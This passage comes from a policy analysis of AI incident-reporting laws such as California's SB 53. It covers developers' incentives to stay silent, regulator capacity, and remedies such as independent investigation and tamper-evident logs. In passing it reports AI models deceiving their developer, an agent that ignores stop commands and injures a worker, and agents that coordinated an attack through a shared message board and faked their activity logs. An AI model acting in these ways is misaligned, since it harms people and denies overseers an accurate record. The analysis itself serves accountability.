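Reporting costs $300,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time. The developer also sees a 10 percent chance that the report will lead to a lawsuit costing $5 million, which adds $500,000. The expected cost of reporting is therefore $800,000.

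If the developer stays silent, it pays nothing unless somebody finds out. In that case, it pays the maximum fine of $1 million and loses another $20 million in business and legal costs because it hid the incident. The expected cost of silence is the chance of discovery multiplied by $21 million.

| Incident | Chance of discovery | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent injures a worker, who hires a lawyer | 50% | $10.5 million | Report |
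| A model deceives its developer inside the laboratory | 2% | $420,000 | Silence |
| The same deception, with a maximum fine of $10 million | 2% | $600,000 | Silence |
| The same deception, with the present fine and better detection | 4% | $840,000 | Report |

On these numbers, the state gets reports about incidents it would probably have heard of anyway and misses the ones that only the developer can see. Doubling the chance of discovery also does more than multiplying the fine by ten. California's legislature weakened both the chance of discovery and the fine while SB 53 was pending. According to the California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that late changes narrowed who qualifies for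 those protections. Contractors do a lot of the testing and data work at AI companies, so some of the people most likely to see a hidden incident have less protection if they reveal it.

By contrast, the secrecy of California's reports could make developers more willing to report. If it reduced the chance of a lawsuit from 10 percent to 2 percent, the expected cost of reporting would be $400,000, slightly less than that of silence in the second row. This is a better argument for confidentiality than the usual one, that it encourages candour, though it depends on the developer trusting the state to keep the report secret.

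Few companies would openly calculate whether reporting an incident is worse for them than staying silent. More often, someone finds a reading of the law that requires no report, and a vague definition makes this easy. Vagueness also makes silence less risky, because a company with a plausible legal excuse suffers less if the incident comes out.

### Reporting everything

A company that faces a penalty for missing a report but none for filing a pointless one will tend to file everything. American banks face these incentives when reporting suspicious transactions, and federal law protects them from lawsuits over what they report. Banks, casinos, money transfer firms and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. A 2018 Bank Policy Institute survey found that law enforcement had followed up on a median of about 4 percent of banks'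 reports. That figure is very low, even considering that the institute represents banks that want a lighter duty and that a report can be useful without a follow-up.

European data protection had a milder problem with over-reporting. A few months after the GDPR took effect, Britain's regulator said it was getting about 500 calls a week about data breaches, roughly a third of them about breaches that nobody had to report.

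Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that broad or ambiguous duties can discourage companies from reporting or overwhelm the regulator with poor data. They recommend starting with a mandatory duty for narrowly defined, severe events and leaving less serious harm to voluntary reports. This advice suits the EU's high-risk rules, where a literal reading of the clause on fundamental rights could bring in thousands of reports about single decisions. It suits frontier models less well. California already has a narrow duty limited mostly to severe harm, and it missed every important case of 2026. Because there are so few frontier developers, receiving too many reports is a much smaller risk than receiving none.

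### Who would read the reports

| Authority | What is known about its capacity |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work, including research and industrial policy |
| National market surveillance authorities | The Commission's 2021 estimate was 1 to 25 full-time staff per country |
| Cal OES | No published figure for SB 53 |
| New York's DIGIT | First full-time employee in September 2026 |
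| NHTSA | About 555 staff after the departures of 2025, down from about 770 |
| FDA, devices | Lost about 15 of 40 AI scientists in one unit in 2025, according to Reuters |

The nearest California figure for the cost of reviewing AI incidents is Cal OES's estimate for writing a guide to sharing information about AI and cybersecurity. The guide would cost $713,000 in the first year, including two temporary staff with AI expertise, according to the California Legislature's *AB 979 (Irwin)* (2025) analysis. Reviewing incidents at the world's largest AI companies would presumably require at least as many specialists.

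Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that reporting systems don't necessarily need large new budgets or agencies and can grow over time. This is right about the size of the task for frontier models, since an office that receives ten reports a year doesn't need a large staff. But it needs people who can tell whether a developer's account is plausible, and developers want to hire the same people. For example, since contributing to the report by Ziosi and colleagues, one person has moved to Cal OES, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

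National authorities in the EU have a harder task, because they will receive reports about hiring tools, credit models and border controls from companies of every size. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. The high-risk rules have been postponed, so governments have until December 2027 to staff these authorities.

NHTSA and the FDA have experience with incident reports but receive more than they can read. NHTSA expects about 38 crash reports every working day. The FDA gets more than two million device reports a year, or about 8,000 every working day, and some of the staff who left the agency in 2025 could recognise an AI fault in a report.

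### Where one report can stop

Suppose an AI agent keeps a warehouse crane moving and breaks a worker's arm in February 2027, and its developer reports the incident to California on time.

Cal OES has to review the report. In August 2026 Snow said that his office was still setting up procedures to involve the right agencies when a report comes in. The report needn't name the other customers who use the same agent, so the office won't learn who they are unless somebody there calls the developer and asks.

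If California's Office of Emergency Services follows up on a report and the developer sends only a summary, SB 53's reporting section gives the office no power to demand logs. The attorney general can issue a subpoena, but he complained that OpenAI answered his with little more than public material. Wei and Heim treat the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory body as a basic design question for incident reporting. California may have the drawbacks of both, because the emergency office can't compel answers, while the attorney general, who enforces the law, can see everything the developer sends.

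Even if the logs show that the agent ignores stop commands in a certain situation, the office can't order the developer to fix it or switch it off. The EU's national authorities could if the agent were part of a high-risk system, and they would have seven days to act. California may get a similar power. In November 2026 a state report recommended wider incident reporting and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to pass most of these changes.

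The last step is telling other companies, but SB 53 doesn't provide for sending reports to other developers, and an incident from February 2027 would probably not appear in a yearly summary before 2028. Cal OES also has a poor record of publishing lessons on time. A California Legislature analysis counted 23 unfinished reviews of past disasters, some dating from 2017. According to a legislator quoted by LAist, the review of the 2018 Camp Fire wasn't published until ten months after the Los Angeles wildfires began in January 2025. Cal OES replied that such reviews take time because of their scale and complexity. An AI incident with one injury is much simpler than a wildfire, but a delay would matter more because developers replace their models every few months.

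### What reports have led to

Reports have led to product changes when many concerned the same fault and the regulator had power over the manufacturer. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Many of the faults were in the software, including some that gave patients the wrong dose. The FDA responded in 2010 by asking manufacturers for more safety evidence before a new pump could go on sale.

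The same thing has happened with AI on a smaller scale. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's robotaxis after learning of 22 incidents, partly from the company's own crash reports. Several of the cars had driven into gates, chains and similar barriers, a pattern that a single crash would not have revealed. Waymo updated its software later that year and recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, and NHTSA closed the investigation two months later. Because recalls are public, other robotaxi companies could check whether their own cars had trouble detecting chains.

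In 2021 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The investigation led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. Four months later NHTSA opened another inquiry because drivers were still crashing after the recall's software update. Without reports of those crashes, it might have assumed that the recall had worked.

Some reports have led to very little. The EU's notice about the Hugging Face break-in led to questions for OpenAI but does not seem to have led to a recall or rule change. The incident did change policy in California, where no report was due. The governor's executive order and the November recommendations followed public disclosures by companies and researchers, and publicity has so far had more effect than any frontier reporting law.

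### Which remedies would help

GovAI's proposals for independent investigation, preserved data and shared lessons each address one of the points where the crane report could stop.

Independent investigators would help most with serious incidents, but only if the developer doesn't set their terms. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the July break-in to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They still learned that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A public body with subpoena power, like the US National Transportation Safety Board, could have asked the questions that OpenAI ruled out. It could be small if it handled only a few cases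 a year.

California has already passed laws on independent organisations that assess AI systems and on a register of AI auditors. Those organisations could supply investigators, but reconstructing an incident takes different skills from assessing a model, and auditors that depend on developers for business have a reason to be lenient with them.

Preserving data should come first, but a duty to keep logs isn't quite enough for AI agents. The agents in the July incident faked parts of their activity logs, so developers would also need to keep a record that their models can't alter. The federal agencies' voluntary practices already recommend tamper-evident logs.

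Sharing lessons needs the least new law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states without specialists rely on states that have them. The reports wouldn't reach other developers, who can fix the same fault in their own models. A regulator could still warn those developers in its own words within days if it had someone who understood the report.
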